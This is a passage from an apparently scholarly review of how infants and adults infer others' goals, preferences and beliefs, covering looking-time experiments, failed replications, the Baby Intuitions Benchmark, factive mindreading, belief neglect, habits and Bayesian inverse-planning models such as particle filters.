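- It jumps the medium barrier for target 2, so $R_2 > 2$.
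- It refuses the high barrier for target 2, so $R_2 < 3$.

Together these give $R_1 < 2 < R_2$, so the character must value target 2 more. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the barriers keep their order. Without the refusals, the two jumps would show only that $R_1 > 1$ and $R_2 > 2$, so target 1 could be worth ten times as much as target 2. The refusal of the high barrier isn't needed for the ranking, but it balances the display. The character approaches each target once and refuses it once, so infants couldn't identify the preferred target just by counting approaches.

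An observer who allows for mistakes, as in a softmax choice model, reaches the same ranking with high probability but not certainty. Liu and colleagues modelled the inference this way, applying Bayes' rule to rewards and costs.

In the test, the character stood on level ground between the two targets and went to one of them. If the infants had worked out what it valued, they should have looked longer when it chose target 1. The researchers tested a total of 80 ten-month-olds, first with barriers, then with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different width.

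| Obstacle | Infants | Looking when it chose target 1 | Looking when it chose target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |
| All | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s |

Each new obstacle ruled out a simpler explanation. Higher barriers required longer and faster jumps, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. The ramps controlled for both. But with both barriers and ramps, the character went higher for target 2, so the infants might have learned only that it goes higher for some targets. The gaps ruled this out because they were all at the same level. Liu and colleagues also compared their model with simpler ones that used only cost, only reward, or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for all the results, including those of several earlier studies.

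The differences are moderate, between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the samples are small. For the barriers, the researchers predicted that looking times would differ but not which would be longer. For the ramps and the gaps, they also predicted the direction, and the results matched. The three results together are therefore more convincing than any one alone.

It is also unclear what the infants count as a cost. It might be how tiring a jump feels or how much physical force it takes. Liu and colleagues note that nobody had tested other costs, such as mental effort or risk. The discomfort of sharing a burrito with a colleague is one of these other costs, and ten-month-olds may not understand it.

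A later experiment found a case where effort alone gives the wrong prediction. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed 14-month-olds two animated characters who could take either of two routes to some apples, both blocked. When each character had its own block to push, 24 infants looked longer if the pair took the route with large blocks, which needed three pushes each, than if they took the route with small blocks, which needed one (10.3 seconds against 8.1), as the naive utility calculus predicts. For another 24 infants, the researchers replaced the two large blocks with a single one that the characters pushed together. The effort was the same, but these infants looked longer when the pair took the easy route (7.5 seconds against 6.0). They seemed to expect the characters to cooperate even though it took more effort.

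One can keep the formula by adding a reward for doing things together. But a theory that adds a reward whenever someone does something that takes effort can explain any behaviour, so this addition needs its own test. If infants subtract effort from a reward that includes the pleasure of cooperating, they should still expect two cooperating characters to choose the lighter of two shared blocks. Vizmathy and colleagues found no evidence of this in a third group of 24 infants. Infants may weigh effort against reward for individuals and use something simpler for pairs.

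### Do infants need to attribute preferences, or minds?

Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra explain the detour results more simply. On their account, infants take a *teleological stance*, relating an action to its outcome and the obstacles in the situation. They assume that the action is an efficient way to reach the outcome, given those obstacles. They don't need to think about what the character wants or believes, so they avoid the calculation over hidden beliefs that makes inverse planning so demanding. This explains the jumping circle and the lowered barrier, but not the results with the ten-month-olds, who ranked the targets even though every jump was efficient. Vizmathy and colleagues describe the naive utility calculus as an extension of the teleological stance. An infant could begin by reasoning about efficiency and later learn to reason about value.

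Researchers also dispute whether a goal depends on a preference. The dispute began with a puzzling finding. If infants see a character repeatedly approach the *only* object on display, they don't look longer when a second object appears and the character goes to that one instead. One proposed explanation was that the infants had attributed a goal to the character but couldn't predict its choice because they didn't know whether it preferred the old object to the new one.

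Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, doubted this, since people often come across new things without giving up what they were doing. If A chases B into a crowd, an observer can expect the chase to continue without learning how A feels about each person there. The infants may never have attributed a goal at all, because moving straight toward the only object in sight is poor evidence of one.

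To test this, they had a red block approach a single object by going round a wall. The wall varied in width, and the block's path varied with it. A second object then appeared. Sixteen nine-month-olds looked for 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. The infants had not seen how the block would respond to the new object, but they expected it to keep going to the old one. Another 16 infants saw the same movements without a wall and showed no reliable difference in looking time (5.1 and 6.0 seconds). A final 16 saw the same movements with a wall too short to require such a wide detour, and they also showed no reliable difference (7.6 and 9.7 seconds).

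So a baby can attribute a goal without having watched anyone choose. Hernik and Southgate conclude that choosing one object over another and moving efficiently are both clues to a goal, and that either can be enough. A supporter of the naive utility calculus could reply that the wall gave the infants information about value, because the block had to take a detour to reach its object. The infants might then have guessed that an object worth a detour was probably worth more than an unknown one. The experiment doesn't rule that out, because the wall that made the path efficient also made the detour necessary.

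Researchers in a different tradition hold that infants understand an action once they can perform it. In one experiment that Robson and Kuhlmeier review, three-month-olds, who are too young to grasp well, wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up Velcro-covered toys. They then expected an adult wearing the same kind of mitten to keep reaching for the same toy after the toys changed places. Infants who hadn't used the mittens did not expect this, even if they had watched someone else use them. Ten-month-olds who had used a cane to pull in a toy later understood an adult who did the same, while those who had only watched did not.

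These results show that infants can learn more from a few minutes of doing something than from watching it. But first-hand experience can't fully explain how infants attribute goals, because they also attribute them to boxes, circles and bodies that move in ways no human body can. The ten-month-olds who ranked targets by the height of the jump couldn't yet walk. They may have generalised from smaller efforts, such as lifting an arm against gravity, or experience may improve an ability they already have.

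The simplest explanation is that babies rely on basic cues. A baby might have learned only that a particular hand goes to the left, or that a particular fish swims to the right. The looking-time experiments were designed to rule this out, and they mostly do, but the same explanation has come up again with a different measure.

### What happens when other laboratories try

Researchers can also use an eye tracker to see where infants look before an outcome, rather than timing how long they look at it. If a baby looks at the ball before the hand gets there, she has predicted where the hand will go. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds make this kind of prediction in the experiment with the swapped objects. When the hand set off, they looked ahead to the object it had been grasping, in its new place.

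Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to repeat this in two laboratories. They ran six experiments with 178 infants aged 11 and 12 months, starting with an animated fish and changing one feature at a time until they had a close copy of the original with a human hand. Infants looked ahead to the old location 423 times and to the old goal 258 times. They did not predict by goal in any of the six experiments, but expected the fish or the hand to go where it had gone before.

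This is a serious failure, but the researchers also tested adults, who looked towards the old location too when they watched the hand. Adults surely know that a hand may be reaching for a particular thing, and they did look towards the goal when they watched an animated animal walk along a forked path. The hand videos are evidently a poor test of what anyone understands, perhaps because they show a bare arm with no person attached.

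Judging an action afterwards may also differ from predicting it in time. Ganglmayer and colleagues mention a study by Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014) in which 15-month-olds took longer to start looking towards a goal than to start looking along a familiar path. If that is right, using a goal to make a prediction takes some work even at 15 months, and an infant who is short of time may predict the familiar path instead.

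Older children have also done poorly on tests of anticipatory looking. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis and colleagues (2021) tested 160 children aged 25 months on a well-known false-belief task. Only 54% correctly looked ahead in a warm-up trial where nobody had a false belief, so the researchers could hardly test the children's understanding of false beliefs.

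The efficiency results have replicated better. Chuey and colleagues repeated the experiment with the lowered barrier over video calls, with 27 infants watching at home. The infants looked for 19.7 seconds at the needlessly high jump and 14.1 seconds at the efficient one, almost the same difference as in the laboratory. Liu co-authored both studies, so this wasn't an independent check. The infants were also between 6 and 13 months old, averaging over ten months, so the study is weaker evidence about six-month-olds than the original.

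The largest tests come from ManyBabies, a consortium that has repeated infant experiments in more than 200 laboratories since 2015. For its ManyBabies 2 project, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues studied 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse came out and hid in one of the boxes. The bear then entered the tunnel and stayed out of sight for four seconds, while an eye tracker recorded which exit the participant was watching.

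In the warm-up trials, the toddlers did look ahead to the correct exit. By the last warm-up trial, about 62% of the time they spent looking at the two exits went to the correct one, compared with 76% for the adults. This suggests that they understood what the bear wanted, although a toddler who was only watching the mouse would look at the same side.

In the more demanding main trials, the mouse moved from one box to the other, and the bear either saw this or didn't. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full results. Adults directed about 58% of their looking at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was and 38% when it didn't, as the researchers expected. For toddlers, the figures were about 56% and 66%. They looked more towards the exit when the bear couldn't know the mouse was there, and the statistical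 evidence for this reversal was strong. The study's summary states that toddlers didn't distinguish knowledge from ignorance as predicted, which is true but understates the result.

Nobody knows why, but the toddlers may have lost track of what the bear had seen, since they mostly watched the moving mouse while the adults kept glancing back at the bear. The researchers also suggest that toddlers might have expected the mouse to give itself away so that the game could continue. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results. This part of the study concerns how toddlers understand what someone else knows, and a toddler who gets that wrong may still understand that the bear wants to catch the mouse.

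ManyBabies 4 is easy to misread in the same way. All 37 of its laboratories used a method that had previously shown infants preferring a character who helps another to one who gets in the way, but they didn't find the preference. This result is about whom infants like. A baby might understand that one character is trying to get up a hill and that another is pushing it back down, without preferring either. A preference would have been indirect evidence that infants understood the goal, but its absence doesn't show that they failed to. McMillan and colleagues can't say whether the phenomenon, the method or some effect of the pandemic explains the missing preference.

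### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Most infant studies test one ability with their own materials, so their results are hard to compare with each other or with a machine's. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested infants and machines on the same six tasks, called the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The tasks use short silent videos of simple shapes moving around a grid. In each task, the viewer first sees eight videos of a shape behaving consistently, then one outcome that should be expected and one that should not. Between 47 and 49 infants, all 11 months old, did each task.

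| Task | What the shape does at first | Outcome that should be surprising | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Goes to the same one of two objects | Goes to the other object after the two swap places | Yes, narrowly |
| Multi-agent | Goes to the same one of two objects | The same shape, and not a newcomer, goes to the other object | No |
| Inaccessible goal | Goes to the same one of two objects | Goes to the other object although it can still reach the usual one | No |
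| Efficient agent | Takes a short path round obstacles | Takes a needlessly long path | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | Takes the same paths with no obstacles there | Neither: viewers should have no expectation | No reliable difference |
| Instrumental action | Fetches a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | Fetches the key when there is no barrier | No |

Stojnic and colleagues call the infants' understanding comprehensive, which seems too strong. The infants clearly expected the shape to move efficiently. They also expected it to keep going to the same object, though that result was only just statistically significant. Across all six tasks combined, they didn't look reliably longer at the surprising outcomes.

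Some of the failures have reasonable explanations. The newcomer in the multi-agent task was interesting in itself, and the infants had never handled a key like the one in the videos. On the instrumental task, the 21 infants who had grown bored with the early videos did look longer when the shape fetched a useless key (7.1 seconds against 5.3), but the other 27 showed the opposite tendency. The researchers made that split after seeing the data, so the pattern should be tested in another experiment.

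The machines were three neural networks. Two learned to predict a shape's next movement, and one learned to predict the next frame of the video. All three trained on thousands of background videos of similar shapes doing simpler things, such as moving to a single object. The researchers used each network's largest prediction error as the measure of its surprise.

The networks lacked both of the infants' expectations. Their predictions did not reflect a general assumption that a shape would take an efficient path. And when the two objects changed places, their measured surprise was higher if the shape went to its usual object in a new location than if it went to a different object in the usual location. Infants' looking times show the opposite pattern. But the infants in Ganglmayer's eye-tracking experiments made the same mistake as the networks, so the difference between infants and networks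 depends partly on how researchers measure infants' expectations.

A model with the assumptions built in does far better. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning with priors at two levels. The upper level describes shapes in general: how strongly they tend to prefer one object, and how efficient they tend to be. The lower level describes the particular shape in the videos. After a few examples, the model can estimate this shape's preferences and efficiency well enough to calculate how plausible its next action is. It was nearly perfect on most of the tasks. It scored higher than the infants, which is possible because the benchmark grades answers by what its designers think a sensible observer should expect. The result is therefore good evidence that the assumptions can solve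 most of these tasks, but weaker evidence that babies work in the same way.

These assumptions greatly reduce the data an observer needs. If a shape goes to a ball on the left in eight videos in a row, "it wants the ball" and "it wants to be on the left" predict every video equally well. Like the chef's request for eggs, the videos don't change the observer's prior over the two goals, and more videos like them wouldn't either. The observer must either start by assuming that goals are more likely to be objects than locations, or see a different kind of evidence, such as a video in which the ball has moved.

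An observer who assumes that people act efficiently also needs less data. She can work out how someone who wants the ball would get around a wall she has never seen, instead of having to learn this for each new arrangement of walls. She can then learn something about the goal from a single detour. With the naive utility calculus, four choices were enough to rank two targets.

These results leave open whether such assumptions must be written into a machine by hand. The three networks were small and trained only on the benchmark's videos, which gave them little reason to learn that objects matter more than places. A system trained on a much wider range of behaviour might learn this, as infants may do from months of watching and grasping. Learning the assumption would take data beforehand, but the system could then apply it to each new case with little computation.

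Assuming that people want objects makes their goals easier to infer, but the assumption is sometimes wrong. A commuter who sits by the same window every morning wants that place, and an observer who is sure that people want objects will keep looking for an object to explain the choice.

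## How people simplify their picture of another mind

An observer can narrow down people's possible goals by assuming that they want objects and avoid wasted effort, but still has to allow for what they believe. Psychologists usually study this with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket because she still thinks the ball is there, but children under four typically say she will look in the box.

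To get this right, a child needs two pictures of the room, one with the ball in the box and one with the ball in the basket. She has to remember which picture is Sally's, keep it unchanged when Anne moves the ball, and use it to predict what Sally will do. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) points out that storing another person's complete picture of the world could take as much memory as storing one's own. Adults find this demanding too. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that just holding someone else's belief in mind takes significant effort.

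In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) discuss a story in which a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one. Maxi might look in the green cupboard if he knows that his mother likes to keep food there, but people ignore this possibility because they know how such stories work. Apperly and colleagues propose that outside such stories, people have to think of a few candidate beliefs themselves and choose the one that others around them would find most plausible.

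People are also selective about which beliefs they mention. If Sally turns her fruit basket upside down to look for her keys, she believes many things, including that she owns a fruit basket, but only her belief that the keys might be in it explains what she is doing. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 people watched a character search boxes for keys and ranked statements about its beliefs. The rankings correlated at 0.81 with a measure of how far each belief had caused the character's actions, compared with 0.36 for how probable the belief was. Participants may still have worked out other beliefs and thought them not worth mentioning.

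An observer can save much more effort by not representing the other person's beliefs at all. She can assume that he knows what she knows, track only which facts he knows, assume his beliefs are correct when working out what he wants, or attribute his action to habit.

### Starting from one's own view

The easiest method is to assume that everyone shares one's own picture of the world. This works whenever two people have seen the same things, as people in the same room usually have.

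Adults sometimes ignore a gap in another person's knowledge even when they know about it. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, a "director" told participants to move objects around a grid. Each participant had first hidden an object in a bag, so the director didn't know what it was. Sometimes the director's description of an object they could both see fit the hidden object better. Participants often took the director to mean the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. *Principles of belief acquisition* (Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that adults tend to neglect what others can't see.

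Nicholas Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people judge another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it step by step until the result seems plausible. Their participants gave more egocentric answers under time pressure and less egocentric ones when they had an incentive to be accurate. One would expect both results if people start from their own view without effort but have to work to correct it.

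But adults don't completely ignore what other people can see. In one eye-tracking study that Low and colleagues describe, listeners looked more at an object that the speaker could also see. In another study, adults counted the dots they could see in a picture of a room. They were slower and made more mistakes when a figure in the picture could see only some of the dots, even though the figure was irrelevant to the task. A follow-up found this interference only when participants believed that the figure could see, so the direction he faced wasn't enough to cause it. People apparently keep some track of what others can see even when they don't need to, which suggests that doing so takes little effort.

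### Tracking which facts someone knows

*Factive mindreading* means tracking which facts another person knows, without representing what they believe. It is called "factive" because a person can know only what is true. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see an apple on a table. Alice already has the apple in her picture of the room, so she only has to tag it as something Bob knows about too. If Bob mistakes the apple for an orange, she can record that he doesn't know what is on the table, but not that he thinks it's an orange.

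*Factive theory of mind* argues that this kind of tracking can count as full theory of mind, because the essential requirements are tracking someone else's understanding of the world and keeping it separate from one's own. Quillien and Taylor-Davies instead asked when factive mindreading is the best strategy for an observer with limited capacity. This kind of analysis is called *resource-rational* because it looks for the best use of limited time, memory and computation.

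The study used a simple game with three closed boxes. Someone puts an item in a random box, and an actor sees this with probability 0.2. With probability 0.05, someone then moves the item to a random box, which may be the same one, without the actor seeing. The actor then chooses a box. An actor who saw the item being hidden chooses that original box about 91% of the time, while one who didn't chooses at random. An observer sees everything and has to predict the actor's choice.

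The observer can't store every detail of the scene, so she compresses it into a mental note. The best rule for making notes solves this problem:

$$\max_{q(z \mid x)} \; I(Y; Z \mid S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X; Z) \le C$$

Here $X$ is the scene (whether the actor saw the hiding, whether anyone moved the item afterwards, and which box it was in first), $Z$ is the note, $Y$ is the actor's choice and $S$ is where the item is now. The rule $q$ gives the probability of each note in each scene. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The best rule is the one whose notes most improve the prediction of an observer who already knows where the item is and can record at most $C$ bits about the scene. Computer scientists call this an information bottleneck.

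The $S$ in the formula accounts for the difference between knowledge and belief. The observer already keeps track of where the item is, since she may want it herself. If the actor's belief is true, recording its content ("the item is in box 3") only repeats what the observer knows, so the useful information is whether the actor knows it too.

In 240 of 300 typical rounds, the actor doesn't see the item being hidden. In 57, the actor sees it being hidden and nobody moves it afterwards. In the other three, someone moves the item after the actor has seen it being hidden. On average, one of these moves puts the item back in the same box, so the actor has a false belief in two rounds and a belief that is true by luck in one. In all three, a factive observer treats the actor as ignorant and expects a random choice, while a belief-tracking observer expects the actor to go back to the box where it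 last saw the item. The two observers' predictions therefore differ in only one round in 100.

For an observer who never makes a mistake in her notes, these probabilities give the following costs and benefits:

| What the observer notes | Information she must record | Share of the possible improvement in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0% |
| Whether the actor knows where the item is | 0.70 bits | 94% |
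| The same, plus the content of the belief after an unseen move | 0.80 bits | 100% |
| The content of the belief whenever the actor has one | 1.04 bits | 100% |

Quillien and Taylor-Davies computed the best strategy for observers with different capacities. With a capacity of 0, the observer makes the same prediction in every scene, giving the item's real location a probability of about 0.44. With a capacity of 0.5, the best strategy is factive, meaning that the observer notes only whether the actor is knowledgeable or ignorant, but it is unreliable, so she sometimes treats a knowledgeable actor as ignorant. With a capacity of 1, she still usually notes only knowledge or ignorance, and records the content of a belief mainly when someone has moved the item unseen. An observer who has enough capacity to represent every belief gains nothing from doing so.

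Factive mindreading loses its advantage if the actor usually sees the item being hidden but it is often moved without the actor seeing, because false beliefs are then frequent. It also loses its advantage if the observer has to make a separate effort to find out where the item is. More boxes make factive mindreading more attractive, because there are more possible beliefs to tell apart.

The researchers then gave their simulated observers tests like those psychologists give to children and apes. The observer with a capacity of 0.5 distinguished knowledgeable actors from ignorant ones, but gave nearly equal probabilities to all three boxes when the actor had a false belief. It also failed when someone took the item out and put it back in the same box while the actor wasn't looking. The actor's belief was still true, but the observer had already changed its note to "doesn't know" and couldn't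 change it back. It did worse here than the observer with no capacity, which always leaned towards the real location and so happened to be right.

Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques can predict what someone who knows where food is will do, but they can't do so reliably when the person's belief about its location is true only by luck. This is better evidence for factive mindreading (tracking what others know rather than what they believe) than their failures with false beliefs. An animal that simply assumed everyone knew the truth would also fail with false beliefs, but it would predict correctly when a belief was true by luck.

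The factive observer fits the evidence from children less well. Three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box, whereas the factive observer only slightly prefers the real location. Starting from one's own view explains their answer better. The toddlers in the ManyBabies study of the bear and the mouse also failed to distinguish knowledge from ignorance in the expected way, although a factive observer should be able to track knowledge.

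Reaction times give some evidence that adults can judge what someone knows without first working out what that person believes. They judge what someone knows at least as fast as what someone believes. If they had to identify the belief and then check whether it was true, judging knowledge should take longer.

Factive notes also help an observer learn from other people. In further simulations by Quillien and Taylor-Davies, an observer who didn't know where the item was saw an actor choose a box. The factive observer trusted the choice if the actor had up-to-date knowledge and ignored it otherwise, as an ideal observer would. They also describe a case where factive notes aren't enough. If Bob wrongly believes that valuable items are red and worthless ones are blue, an observer who knows about his mistake can use his choice to pick the other box, but one who knows only that he is ignorant learns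 nothing from it.

### One system or two?

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill explain low-effort mindreading differently. Their *two-systems account*, as set out by Low and colleagues, starts from two puzzles. First, three-year-olds give the wrong answer aloud in false-belief tasks, but in some experiments they look at the right place. Second, adults are slow to answer an unexpected question about someone's false belief, which suggests they hadn't already worked it out. Yet in another study, adults who only had to move a computer mouse to a ball took a path that bent towards where a bystander wrongly thought the ball was.

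According to Apperly and Butterfill, people have an efficient system that is present in infancy, works quickly and needs little attention, and a flexible system that develops later and is slow and demanding. The efficient system records relations between people, objects and places, such as where Sally last saw the ball, so it can predict that Sally will look in the basket, which a factive observer can't do. But it can't represent how someone thinks of an object. If Lucy doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are the same object, she can believe that one is above the horizon and the other isn't. The efficient system would treat these as beliefs about a single object, and only the flexible system could distinguish them.

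The account therefore predicts that fast, automatic responses will go wrong when someone is mistaken about an object's identity. *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot* tested this on three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. An actor who wants a blue robot sees one move from box A to box B, and then sees a red robot move from B to A. There is only one robot, blue on one side and red on the other, and it turned round inside box B. The actor should therefore expect to find the blue robot in B. Four-year-olds and most adults gave that answer aloud, but participants of all ages looked towards A, where the robot was. They did not make this error when the actor was wrong only about an object's location.

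The main rival view is that people have a single system from infancy. On this view, three-year-olds understand false beliefs but fail the spoken task because they also have to choose between answers and suppress what they know themselves. Its supporters point to an experiment in which 17-month-olds watched a thief replace a rattling toy with a silent one. The infants looked longer if the silent toy didn't resemble the original, as if they expected the thief to try to fool the owner. Low and colleagues reply that this would be a strange plan, since the owner would discover the theft as soon as she shook the toy. They also note that children's self-control varies across cultures without corresponding differences on false-belief tasks.

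Whether people track beliefs automatically is also in doubt. A prominent experiment by Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010) seemed to show that adults do, but *A second look at automatic theory of mind* traced the critical result to inconsistencies in the timing of an attention check. The evidence from infants has also weakened since 2016, as the failed replications with toddlers show. If infants don't reliably track beliefs, there is less for an early system to explain.

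A person can use two strategies without having two systems. Quillien and Taylor-Davies's observers all solve the same optimisation problem, yet their strategies can change abruptly as capacity increases. With five boxes, an observer jumps from two kinds of note (knows and doesn't know) to seven (those two plus one for each possible belief). A child whose capacity grew gradually could therefore appear to have acquired a new system. The blind spot for identity is harder to explain this way, because the box game has no single object that someone could mistake for two.

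### Treating beliefs as correct

An observer can also save effort through *belief neglect*, which means inferring what someone values as if that person's beliefs were correct. Suppose somebody has filled an oat milk carton in an office fridge with cow's milk, and Maya pours some into her coffee. A colleague who knows what is in the carton, and neglects Maya's beliefs, will conclude that she likes cow's milk. As long as nobody changes the cartons, he will correctly predict that she uses the same one tomorrow. He will only discover his mistake if the situation changes, for example if he buys her cow's milk.

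In *Belief Neglect*, Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman (2025) found that participants neglected another agent's beliefs when they could predict its behaviour without them. This seemed to be the default, because participants were able to infer beliefs but became sensitive to them only after training on a task that required it.

Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues found in *Beliefs about desires* that even four- and five-year-olds expect someone who knows the options to make more stable and more rewarding choices than someone who doesn't. A child who understands this knows that someone's first choice among unfamiliar options is weak evidence of what they like.

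Unlike people who show belief neglect, participants in the food-truck experiments took careful account of what a hungry student could see and had expected to find. Baker and colleagues asked them about the student's beliefs as well as his desires, and those questions may have had the same effect as the training. If so, experiments that include questions about beliefs will tend to overestimate how often people think about beliefs unprompted.

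Nasvytis and colleagues describe this as a sensible way to allocate mental effort. That is reasonable if the observer only wants to predict routine behaviour. But her predictions can be correct even when she has misunderstood what the person wants, so she may never have the experience that would make her pay attention to the person's beliefs. That would leave her poorly equipped to act on the person's behalf.

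### Treating actions as habits

All of these observers still assume that people choose actions to get what they want. But people often act from habit, and habits are easy to predict because an observer only needs to know what the person did before.

Habits can mislead an observer inferring a goal. In a classic experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, while rats with extensive training kept pressing it. An observer who assumed the second group was planning would conclude that those rats still wanted the food.

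In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether observers allow for habit. They showed 264 adults a map on which a person took the shortest route from work to home either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. After two repetitions, 94% of participants predicted that the person would take it, compared with 86% after eight. The researchers then told all participants that the person had kept to the old route and asked them to explain why. Words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot" appeared in 43% of the explanations after two repetitions and 57% after eight.

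So people have a concept of habit and apply it more when someone has repeated an action more often. Other explanations are possible, since eight repetitions might also suggest that the person likes the route. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked 51 people directly about habit. A man called Bob had just moved to a new town, and participants estimated how likely he was to take the shortcut rather than keep to his old route after between five and 100 days of commuting. They put the probability that he would keep to his old route at about 0.3 after five days, and it rose with more days but levelled off at around 0.5.

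These estimates are probably too low. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. Observers seem to assume planning too readily, even though predicting a habit would take less effort. The map may have encouraged this by showing the shortcut clearly from above, so that participants hardly had to plan at all. They may also have started from their own view, forgetting that Bob couldn't see the shortcut as easily.

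### Deciding whether to think about someone else's mind

An observer who can reason about another person's mind in several ways also has to decide how much effort to put into it. Sometimes the best decision is to ignore the other person and get on with her own task.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured this decision with a computer game. The player has to reach a treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. To pass a barrier, she needs an amulet of the same colour, which only one of several wizards has. Other characters usually know which wizard has it, but they may be heading for a different chest. At each step, the player can move or watch another character take a step.

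The researchers' model compares the expected cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

$$Q_{\text{obs}} = \sum_i p_i \left[ c_{\text{obs}}\, T_i + C_i \right]$$

Each $i$ is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and $p_i$ is its probability. $T_i$ is how many steps the player would need to watch if the hypothesis were true, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the cost of watching each step, and $C_i$ is the cost of finishing the task afterwards. The player should watch if $Q_{\text{obs}}$ is lower than the cost of acting now.

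Suppose she expects to need 12 steps on her own, and each step she spends watching adds one to her total. If the other character needs the same amulet, she will learn which wizard is the right one after two steps of watching and have six steps to go, a total of eight. If the character is heading for a chest with no barrier, she will spend three steps finding that out and still have 12 to go, a total of 15. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected total with watching is 11.5 steps, so she should watch. If there is an 80% chance that the character is heading for the open chest, the expected total rises to 13.6, so she should set off on her own.

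Across four experiments with different numbers of chests and characters, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their actual watching times at between 0.90 and 0.95. In the first experiment, with one chest and one expert, the correlation was 0.94. It fell to 0.66 for a version that weighed costs but didn't reason about the expert's mind, and to 0.06 for one that reasoned about the expert's mind but ignored costs, largely because it predicted long watching when the wizards were so close that people barely watched.

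This is good evidence that people watch others only when they expect to learn something useful. It is weaker evidence that they save mental effort, because the model penalizes only steps in the game. To decide whether watching is worthwhile, the model has to simulate what the other character would do under each hypothesis, which is much of the computation that a busy observer would want to avoid. The researchers also computed the probabilities of the hypotheses in advance. Someone with little time would need a quicker way to decide, perhaps by learning from experience which tasks require attention to other minds, as the participants in the belief-neglect study did.

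## Planning and sampling only as much as needed

Even after deciding to think about someone's goal, an observer can save effort by planning only as far as the person has got and testing a few possibilities instead of all of them. Computer scientists have built programs that do both, and some psychologists think people do something similar.

### Guessing with samples

*Monte Carlo sampling* means estimating a quantity from random examples instead of calculating it exactly. For example, you can estimate how often you win at patience by playing a hundred games and counting the wins. More games give a better estimate, but you need four times as many to halve the typical error.

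A *particle filter* applies this idea to evidence that arrives gradually. The observer keeps a set of guesses, called particles, and weights each by how well it has explained the evidence so far. Take the chef who sends for eggs in a restaurant that sells twice as many soufflés as frittatas. If the observer draws ten guesses from that prior, about seven will be "soufflé" and three "frittata". Suppose a chef making a soufflé beats the whites separately nine times in ten, and one making a frittata does so one time in ten. When this chef beats the whites separately, each soufflé guess gets a weight of 0.9 and each frittata guess a weight of 0.1. The soufflé guesses now have 6.3 of the total weight of 6.6, or 95%, which matches the exact answer to the nearest percent.

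The observer then *resamples*, drawing ten new guesses from the old ones in proportion to their weights. This saves her from spending effort on unlikely guesses, but there is a 63% chance that all ten new guesses will be "soufflé". If that happens and the chef is actually making a frittata, the observer will have no correct guess left, however much evidence she sees. A particle filter with few particles therefore needs a way to bring back discarded guesses.

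### Planning no further than the person has

Softmax models of choice assume that the person knows roughly how good every action is, so the observer has to know it too. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their simulated person is *boundedly rational*, which here means he tries to plan well but can plan only a limited amount at a time.

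He searches for a route to his goal by exploring possible future states one after another. In the main experiments, each state he explores has a 5% chance of counting against the search, and the search ends the second time this happens. He therefore explores 38 states on average, but sometimes far fewer or far more. He tends to explore the states that look most promising:

$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

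Here $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to state $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal $g$, and $\gamma$ controls how random the search is. When the search ends, he follows the resulting partial plan, then plans again from wherever he is. He also replans if something unexpected happens.

The formula resembles softmax choice, but the randomness is in the planning rather than in each action. Someone who has made a bad plan will follow it for several steps, whereas a softmax agent's mistakes are independent from one step to the next.

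The observer's side of the method is a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS:

1. She draws a set of guesses from the prior. Each guess consists of a goal and a plan, which is empty at first.
2. At each step, she checks which guesses have no planned action for the present state. She extends only those plans, using the same kind of short random search as the person.
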